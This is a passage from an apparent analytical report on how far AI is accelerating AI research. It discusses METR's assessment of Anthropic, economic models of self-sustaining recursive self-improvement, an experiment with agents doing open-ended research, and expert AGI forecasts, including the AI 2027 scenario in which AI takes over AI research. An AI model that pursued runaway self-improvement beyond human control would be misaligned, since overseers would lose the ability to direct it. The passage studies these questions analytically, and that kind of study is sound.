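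In February 2026, METR reported results from its attempt to repeat the trial. Developers from the first study now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though chance could explain either result. The trial probably missed the work on which AI helped most, because many developers refused to take part or held back tasks rather than work without AI.

In May, METR (2026) published a survey in which technical workers typically said that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. They estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The trend is plausible, but METR's trial found that around March 2025 AI slowed developers down while they felt faster. The survey covers a different and wider group, so it does not contradict the trial, but the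 trial is a reason to discount the size of the reported gains.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic has published more about its own use of AI than most companies. The amount of code its engineers produced stayed nearly constant from 2021 to 2024, then rose quickly. According to Kwa, output per person was 2.5 times the earlier level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic reported a figure of 8 times for the second quarter, but called it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

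The figures have since risen much higher. According to Infobae's October 2026 article on an Anthropic securities filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, and Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. This estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The share of work led by AI also doesn't measure speed, because Claude might lead many projects that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do.

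Kwa estimated how much eight times as much code might increase research output. In the simplest version, research output is the amount of code raised to the power β, multiplied by the amount of everything else raised to the power 1 − β, where β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If β was one half and AI helps with nothing else, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

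This answer barely depends on how well code can substitute for other work, because an eightfold increase in code implies a larger coding speedup when code is a poor substitute. In that case, researchers will have moved their time to other tasks, leaving only 17% of it for coding. They must then be coding about 23 times faster, and their overall output is 2.75 times higher. If code is an excellent substitute, they will spend nearly all their time on it and need to be only about four times faster, and their overall output is 3.07 times higher.

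The same reasoning rules out the assumption behind the 1.6 figure that the mix of work stays fixed. If researchers who spent half their time coding had kept the same mix, they could at most have doubled their code, even if coding took no time. Anthropic's engineers must therefore be writing code that they would not have written before.

That extra code may be worth little. Kwa gives examples from METR, such as a web page for watching long-running agents and a reworking of a project's statistics to check one result. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. The estimate falls to about 2 if one adjusts for the wordiness seen in METR's trial and assumes that AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code. Kwa's overall guess is 2.5, but other METR staff disagree with the method.

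If the later figure of 45 counts code in the same way, Kwa's simple formula gives 6.7. That estimate is much less trustworthy, because the result barely depends on the assumptions only when the amount of code has risen roughly seven or eight times. A more than fivefold jump in one or two quarters may also reflect a change in what engineers bother to write more than an increase in how much research they do.

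Staff estimates are even weaker evidence. In March 2026, Anthropic employees typically said AI had raised their output fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic valued its AI tools as much as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passed, including time in meetings and thinking as well as at the keyboard. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

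### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the speedup was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and studying internal records of test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

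METR's access was exceptional but incomplete. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes measurements from the main stages of training and forecasts for a future model. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.) METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

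Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear answers. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. The index combines many benchmarks into one score, which allows comparisons between models that took different tests. In Epoch's original, a model of ability C has an expected score on a test of difficulty D of

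1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a controls how sharply the score rises with ability. Nobody observes C or D. A statistical procedure finds the values that best fit all the results together. METR placed each model at the date when most Anthropic employees could use it, which let it include models that the company never released.

On this index, scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made nearly two years of its earlier progress in one year. But the interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. Other reasonable choices change the answer more:

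| Analysis | Recent rate compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

The range in the second row is so wide because ability has no natural unit, unlike length or weight. A model that starts to pass the hardest tests has improved a little if the statistical procedure treats them as only slightly harder than the rest, and a lot if it treats them as much harder. Brinsa reports that most of METR's alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the data alone are not enough to determine which is right.

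METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The narrower analysis may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the wider comparison would underrate its recent models and 1.4 would be too low. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right.

### A jump or a faster climb?

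Mowshowitz argues that a single jump can't explain the apparent acceleration in Anthropic's models, because the unreleased models show that progress has stayed fast since the jump. The jump came with the Mythos models, which belong to a larger family than the Opus models that had previbeen Anthropic's best. If they brought only a one-off improvement, a straight line through the later points on a graph would be too steep and would wrongly predict continued progress at that rate. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at released models could still defend this explanation.

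Progress may have both jumped and sped up. In *dprkay's Shortform* on the LessWrong forum, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos fits the data quite well if progress is also 1.63 times as fast as before. That would still be a large acceleration, but it would leave less to attribute to AI.

Brinsa also notes that Anthropic may have been going through a slow stretch before late 2025, which would make any normal period look fast by comparison. Hiring can also speed up research, and one Anthropic researcher named it as probably the biggest factor. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, emphasises that METR confidently rules out faster growth in training compute. Extra chips would otherwise have been the obvious explanation.

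### How much of it is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and that other causes mattered more in late 2025. This guess is not based on any published calculation. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure.

If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.8 times the old rate with AI as the only change, and at 1.2 times without it. Over a full year at the doubled rate, AI would add nearly ten months of progress, measured at the old rate. It probably added less in the year to October 2026, because it contributed less at the start. This estimate is still the nearest thing to a measurement of whether existing AI makes better AI arrive sooner. The systems responsible are mostly general language models, which are narrow only in that they do best on checkable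 tasks and learn little that lasts from their own work.

Most of this help still depends on people. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". This finding is consistent with Claude leading a quarter of the work if the projects it leads are mostly less important.

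Better analysis would not remove some of the index's limits. It covers tasks with clear answers, and nobody knows how closely progress on them tracks progress in open-ended work. The best models are also getting fewer and fewer questions wrong on the older tests, which leaves less room to measure improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, similarly warn that public models' research abilities are getting harder to measure as they improve.

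### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company told METR it was protecting information that could speed up other AI developers. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which a reader would need to check the 80% figure. METR acknowledges that much of the removed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

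Anthropic's reason is credible, since a list of what worked would be valuable to a competitor, but the public still has to rely on METR's word. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where the redactions mattered. It disclosed that one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR admits that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions.

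In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the company was less certain in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. The public statement was accurate, but it didn't show how close the estimate was to two.

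Two is also the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the assessment shows that Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

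That conclusion is a little hasty, because the policy requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If that period included a slow stretch, the fastest sustained rate was higher than METR's baseline, and doubling it would require a larger speedup than METR found. Anthropic itself said in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

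### How much faster would the researchers have to be?

Cotra estimates that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, better methods have to supply all of the acceleration. If better methods used to provide between half and two thirds of progress, they would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double.

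Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two are equally important and the supply of chips for experiments has not sped up, labour must increase by the square of the required gain. Cotra allows for uncertainty by using a gain of 2 to 3 times, which requires labour to speed up by a factor of 4 to 9. The easiest discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so the labour speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's final estimate is a factor of about 10, but Cotra stresses that the true number could be much higher or lower.

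In October, Anthropic staff said in informal polls that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra finds the agreement with her own estimate surprisingly good, but the polls are weak support for it. Employees voted with emoji on the company's chat system, and a METR trial had shown that people can misjudge whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. Cotra's estimate also depends on METR's doubling being real and mostly due to AI.

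That figure is hard to reconcile with Kwa's estimate of about 2.5 for the second quarter, a few months earlier. Both could be roughly right, because Kwa's estimate covered only the help AI gives with coding, and Anthropic's models have improved since then. But a fourfold rise so quickly would be remarkable. It seems more likely that one of the estimates is far off, perhaps because research needs less extra labour than Cotra assumes, or because hiring and other causes explain more of the acceleration than METR thinks.

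Either way, the assessment surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose model of research Kwa had used, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Several forecasters have since moved their predicted dates for AGI earlier. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. However, the acceleration could still depend on a growing supply of chips and researchers, in which case it would not be self-sustaining.

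## Can AI that is strong only on checkable tasks produce general intelligence?

AI speeds up AI research most where a program can check the results. A system that is strong at such tasks could help produce AGI by repeatedly improving its successors. For this cycle to continue without ever more researchers and chips, each improvement would have to make the next ones easy enough to find. The improvements would also have to extend to abilities that no automatic test measures. The best available estimate suggests that the cycle is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger. However, if AGI depends on only a few missing methods, a narrow system that does AI research might not need this cycle to help produce it.

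### When progress sustains itself

Economists describe loops of this kind with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1% and nothing else changes. If 1% more fertiliser produces 0.5% more wheat, the elasticity is 0.5.

Cunningham and colleagues apply this idea to algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a new method reaches the same ability with half the training compute. Higher efficiency affects later discoveries directly, since researchers have more to build on but have also used up some of the easier ideas. It also affects them through a loop, because better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of the two elasticities around it. Progress keeps speeding up, with no growth in researchers or chips, if

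direct effect + (effect of capability on discovery × effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1% gain in efficiency directly raises the rate of discovery by 0.4%. It also makes AI 0.3% more capable, and each 1% of capability raises the rate of discovery by 1.5%. The total increase in the rate of discovery is therefore 0.4 + 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.85%. When efficiency doubles, the rate of discovery becomes about 1.8 times as high (2^0.85). It would have to double for efficiency to keep growing by the same percentage, so growth slows by about 10% with each doubling.

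Suppose AI is more useful to researchers, and each 1% increase in capability raises the rate of discovery by 2.5%. The total is 0.4 + 2.5 × 0.3 = 1.15, so growth speeds up by about 11% with each doubling.

Fully automating AI research would therefore not guarantee an acceleration, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. If ideas get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them, progress slows even with no people involved. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect has been well below 1, and companies have needed more and more research to keep growth steady.

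A total above 1 also doesn't determine how quickly the acceleration happens. If each new AI model takes a year to train and put to work, the loop completes only one cycle a year. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this delay in a similar model. The elasticities can also change, so a loop that sustains itself today may stop doing so later.

### An estimate from September 2026

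Cunningham and colleagues apply the condition to real data by measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score from which Anthropic adapted its own index. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling every year, which implies that research effort must double each time efficiency doubles to keep the pace steady. Doubling efficiency also raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if 4.5 extra points are enough to roughly double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

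The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by spring 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. That is about 9% per point, compounded, so a 4.5-point increase would raise research effort by only about half.

Even 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. Staff may have overestimated their gains, and labour is only part of research effort. If labour counts for half and experiments for the rest, quadrupling labour only doubles the effort, and the figure falls to about 4%. But the average also hides an increase over the period. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing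 used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

The 15% threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on the assumption that efficiency triples each year, and the paper lists other estimates. If efficiency grows tenfold a year with the same inputs, which is also plausible, the threshold falls to about 7%. The 9% estimate is then above the threshold, which reverses the verdict. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold, the threshold rises to about 18%. AI companies could narrow this range by publishing how much they spend on researchers, experiments and AI assistance. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on spending on AI assistance.

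### Does METR's assessment change the answer?

METR's later finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before does not show that the loop sustains itself, because Anthropic's staff and computing power were still growing. In a simple version of the model where only the number of researchers grows, at a steady rate, the long-run pace of progress is proportional to 1/(1 − total). With the invented numbers above, the total is 0.4 without help from AI. If AI adds 1 × 0.3, the total rises to 0.7 and the pace doubles, but progress would still fade if the company stopped hiring.

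More recent evidence does suggest that AI has become more useful to researchers for each point of capability. In October, Anthropic's staff estimated their gain at about 12 times. Over the same 16 points, that would be 17% per point, which is above the threshold. But the October models are more capable than Opus 4.8, so the gain covers more than 16 points and is smaller per point. And if labour is half of research effort, 12 times the labour means only about 3.5 times the effort, or 8% per point.

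Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could automate its own development, makes a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report* (2026). Davidson treats the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Progress doubled even though the chip supply was growing no faster than before, which Davidson thinks rules out the most pessimistic view, that extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips. A chip shortage could still matter later, and Davidson concludes that it "could go either way".

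Research may also speed up while each improvement takes more work. If a thousand AI agents find in a week an improvement that would once have taken ten researchers a year, research has become faster, but the total work may have increased. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, therefore sets a stricter test for recursive self-improvement, in which each system must help produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work. Progress that fails this test can still accelerate as long as companies keep adding computing power. METR's year of fast progress is also a short period for judging such a trend. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of research on self-improving AI, warns that gains over a few generations of systems need not continue.

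### Faster progress at what?

The loop depends only on the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms. These overlap with the broad capabilities that matter to the economy, since software companies also need good code. But a model could improve faster and faster at AI research while improving only slowly at running a school.

Broad capabilities will also accelerate only if better algorithms keep helping them. In the example with a total of 1.15, if each 1% gain in efficiency weakens the effect of algorithms on broad capabilities by 0.2%, the figure for broad capabilities is 1.15 − 0.2 = 0.95. This is below 1, so their growth slows even though algorithmic progress is accelerating. A lack of data could weaken the effect in this way, for example where decisions take years to show results.

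Progress already appears uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that this may not extend to tasks that are harder to check. Progress had not sped up in the same way on another test, in which models had no outside tools, though there was too little early data to be sure. METR's doubling also applies only to well-specified tasks.

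Tests may miss whole kinds of ability. Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, an essay from late 2024, imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics, swimming and climbing. It seems ready to win every event, but when it is entered in tennis, it cannot react to an opponent. The essay argues that people judge AI on tasks that are easy to evaluate, which are also the easiest to train on. It also argues that AI probably could not lead its own improvement without several more human breakthroughs. AI's share of research has grown a great deal since then, but mostly in coding, which is easy to evaluate.

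The loop could also stall because AI finds only some kinds of improvement. If AI speeds up only one part of training, the other parts limit the total gain, just as the rest of a research project limits the gain from faster coding. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt because progress accelerates and then slows.

They expect AI to help most where checking takes little time or computing power, such as making a finished model run faster. They expect it to help less with a new overall design, because the design's value may become clear only after a large and expensive training run. ASI-Evolve, for example, could score its new forms of attention automatically, but only in models far smaller than the leading ones.

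### Chips, data and judgement

Experiments already use most of the computing power that goes into AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and the rest for final training runs. An attempt to measure how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips was inconclusive.

Chips may also limit how much a discovery helps. One study the paper cites found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In an extreme case, a better algorithm might be useless without a bigger computer. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a formula in which capability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of computing power and algorithmic efficiency. If computing power is 10, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles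 capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 20 adds nothing.

A more hopeful explanation for the same pattern is that researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected larger computers every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, both human researchers and AI systems doing research would have more reason to look for methods that don't need more chips.

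The supply of chips depends on money, electricity and politics. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips. When Cunningham and colleagues include this in the loop, progress can sustain itself even if better algorithms alone would not be enough. This wider loop is probably slower, because companies have to sell the products and build the data centres first.

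Data could be a bottleneck too. Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Better filtering of web pages may give a large benefit only once. AI can help more with practice tasks, because it can produce new ones indefinitely. But the tasks written by DeepSeek's agent came with programs to check the answers, so this kind of help is weakest for the abilities that narrow systems lack.

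The evidence on judgement is mixed. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 did better than the researchers half of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. But a research project requires many such decisions in a row, and researchers also have to notice when an earlier decision was wrong.

### Two research projects without a score

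In the summer of 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested this kind of judgement directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the main questions of two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and chips for experiments. One of the original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference. The answers were not yet public, so the agents could not have learned them in training or found them online.

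One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its internal values. The other was how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm should sound when new data make the predictions less accurate, but not when the data change harmlessly, and it must work without access to the right answers.

The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired crashed machines, and ran hundreds of experiments. The reviewers also thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But on a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper scored 2 and the alarm paper scored 1, both clear rejections.

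The agents' main problem was giving up on good ideas too soon. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agent working on the alarm rejected six approaches within 14 hours, using small or artificial tests, and then argued that no alarm of the intended kind could beat simpler methods. The reviewer agreed that the signals it had tried do not work, but called the general conclusion a huge leap. The agent had more than 100 hours left but never went back to look for a different approach.

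The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance over about 15 rounds of revision. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. They finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use their scores as a training signal, and open-ended research would become more like a checkable task. The study cannot show whether AI reviewers can do this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

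Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. Sol used better data but made many of the same mistakes. It also spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. The similar result makes it less likely that the first agents failed because of their software.

The study is small, and its design has other weaknesses. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. The original researchers had spent months on their projects, while the agents had six days. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But the reviewers' specific complaints, such as small hand-picked data sets and conclusions that did not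 follow, are hard to explain as bias.

The models in the study were not the strongest even at the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited Claude Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research and the team could not test them. More capable models have come out since, so the study is good evidence about what agents could do in mid-2026 but weak evidence about what they can do now. Before the experiment, nine of 11 colleagues had predicted that an agent would get stuck on technical errors it could not fix, but even with these models that did not happen.

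### Could a narrow researcher find the missing methods?

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that automating AI research might not require the skills they tested. Agents do much better when the goal is to improve a number. The study lists several cases in which agents beat skilled people, including training a small language model as quickly as possible and using weak models to train stronger ones.

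Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system working to raise a benchmark score could find algorithms that learn from very little data and keep updating a model while people use it. Lasting learning is one of the main abilities that current models lack, so finding such algorithms could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

For example, people could build a simulated company with its own rules, customers and software, and put AI models to work there for a simulated month. The score would be how many fewer mistakes a model makes in the fourth week than in the first, with a limit on how much practice it gets. An AI doing the research could then try thousands of learning methods on small models and test the best ones on larger models. People would choose the goal once, and the AI would not need to judge which questions are interesting. A method that worked might then help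 a model learn from a manager's corrections in a real job, where no program can check the work.

Language models began with the checkable task of predicting text, and their success is a precedent for a narrow goal producing broad results. This can happen when reaching the goal requires general abilities.

The difficulty is designing a score that does require it. A search over thousands of methods will find any weakness in the simulation, and the winning method might work only in simulated companies. People would have to test the winners on real work, which is slow, and then correct the simulation. Learning over months or years is also expensive to test, even in a simulation. Patel's objection, that a researcher without a child's ability to learn is unlikely to discover how to create it, applies here to some extent, because a poor learner may not recognise a good test of learning. But people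 can supply much of that judgement, as they do in AI companies today.

This makes a partnership between people and narrow AI more plausible than a narrow system working alone. It also means the loop does not have to sustain itself. Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, even if it never accelerated further. If the missing methods would otherwise take ten years to find, a threefold speed-up would cut that to about three and a half.

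## When do experts expect general intelligence?

Forecasts made in 2026 for the arrival of AGI range from 2027 to the second half of the century. In the spring, a large panel of experts gave AGI roughly a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. In November, a small group that specialises in AI forecasts gave a more capable kind of AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The two groups mostly disagree about how much work is left and how much AI will speed it up. Their different definitions explain little of the gap.

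### Surveys before 2026

For years, the main evidence came from surveys of AI researchers. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported median estimates of a 50% chance that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. The research group AI Impacts later ran larger surveys of people who had published at leading AI conferences, including one in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and one in 2023, after its release. The median date for a 50% chance was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, according to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

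The 2047 date depends heavily on wording. It answers a question about when machines will outperform people at every task. AI Impacts also asked when machines would outperform people in every occupation, and *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* gives a median answer of 2116. Treating the two as versions of one question gives a combined date of 2073. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every job, yet the date for occupations is 69 years later. Some respondents may have been thinking about how long employers would take to accept the machines, although the question was about feasibility. Such a large gap between answers to similar questions suggests that many researchers had no settled date in mind.

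Turning the answers into one date also requires judgement. Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that analysts must choose how to fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves. Suppose three researchers put the chance of AGI by 2047 at 90%, 60% and 0%. The mean is 50%, which makes 2047 the date of even odds, but using the median, 60%, would make that date earlier.

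In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich says that most survey respondents probably don't analyze risk carefully. They may not estimate dates carefully either. Another researcher, who had ignored an invitation to take part, suspected that junior people were more likely to reply because they get less email.

Other large surveys have asked researchers about AGI but not when they expect it. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up the methods of the time was unlikely to produce AGI. Tech Brew (2025) reported on another survey, in which 51% of researchers agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. On 7 November, Sandle (2026) reported on the newest survey in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems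 and catastrophic risk*. More than half of researchers in that survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, a view they could hold whether they expected AGI in 2028 or in 2045.

### The expert panel of spring 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that answers questions about AI every month. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The institute also asks the same questions of members of the public and "superforecasters", people who have predicted world events with unusual accuracy.

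The panel gave its dates for AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
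- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

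The year 2050 is easy to misread, because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. To get the overall chance, one has to multiply by 80%:

| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance therefore reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine the median answers to two questions, which may have come from different people.

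The standard is also high. A system that matched the median professional everywhere would meet several of the definitions discussed earlier but not this one. A system that a company kept for its own use would also fail it. A footnote in the institute's article gives yet another version of the standard, which is beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The forecast date is the year when most panelists would agree that AGI exists, which could come well after the first system that meets the conditions. People still disagree about whether 2026 models meet weaker definitions.

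The panel's other answers suggest that many members expect AI to transform society without meeting this standard. The institute asked about the Technological Richter Scale, forecaster Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture is at level 9, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, compared with the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039 that the panel's answers imply.

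The panel's opinions changed slowly between summer 2025 and spring 2026. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the Richter question both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

In an earlier question, the institute asked what percentage of panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by the end of 2030. It reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that these are different, since someone could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of a large panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report, according to the comments under the launch post *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question avoids this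 mistake by asking directly for a probability, although that probability still concerns a vote.

### The AI Futures Project in November 2026

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people at everything. The group's members later came to expect slower progress. On 10 November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) returned to dates close to those in the scenario.

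They forecast two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. It could be narrow in subject, because it only has to be good at AI research. The second, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, so it would count as AGI under almost any definition that leaves out physical work.

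All the update's contributors think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The biggest reason for the change was METR's assessment that Anthropic's progress had doubled, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that progress is now about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be because of AI, close to the earlier figure of 1.8. Three months earlier, their own model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings.

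They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how far AI has automated each research task | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point of benchmark score | July or December 2027 |
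| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, if better software alone can sustain the acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The straight-line method assumes that progress gets no faster than it has been recently, yet still reaches the milestone by the end of 2027. Lifland and colleagues' forecast therefore doesn't require runaway acceleration, but it does require the recent pace to continue and AI to already be fairly close to the best people at judging which experiments to run.

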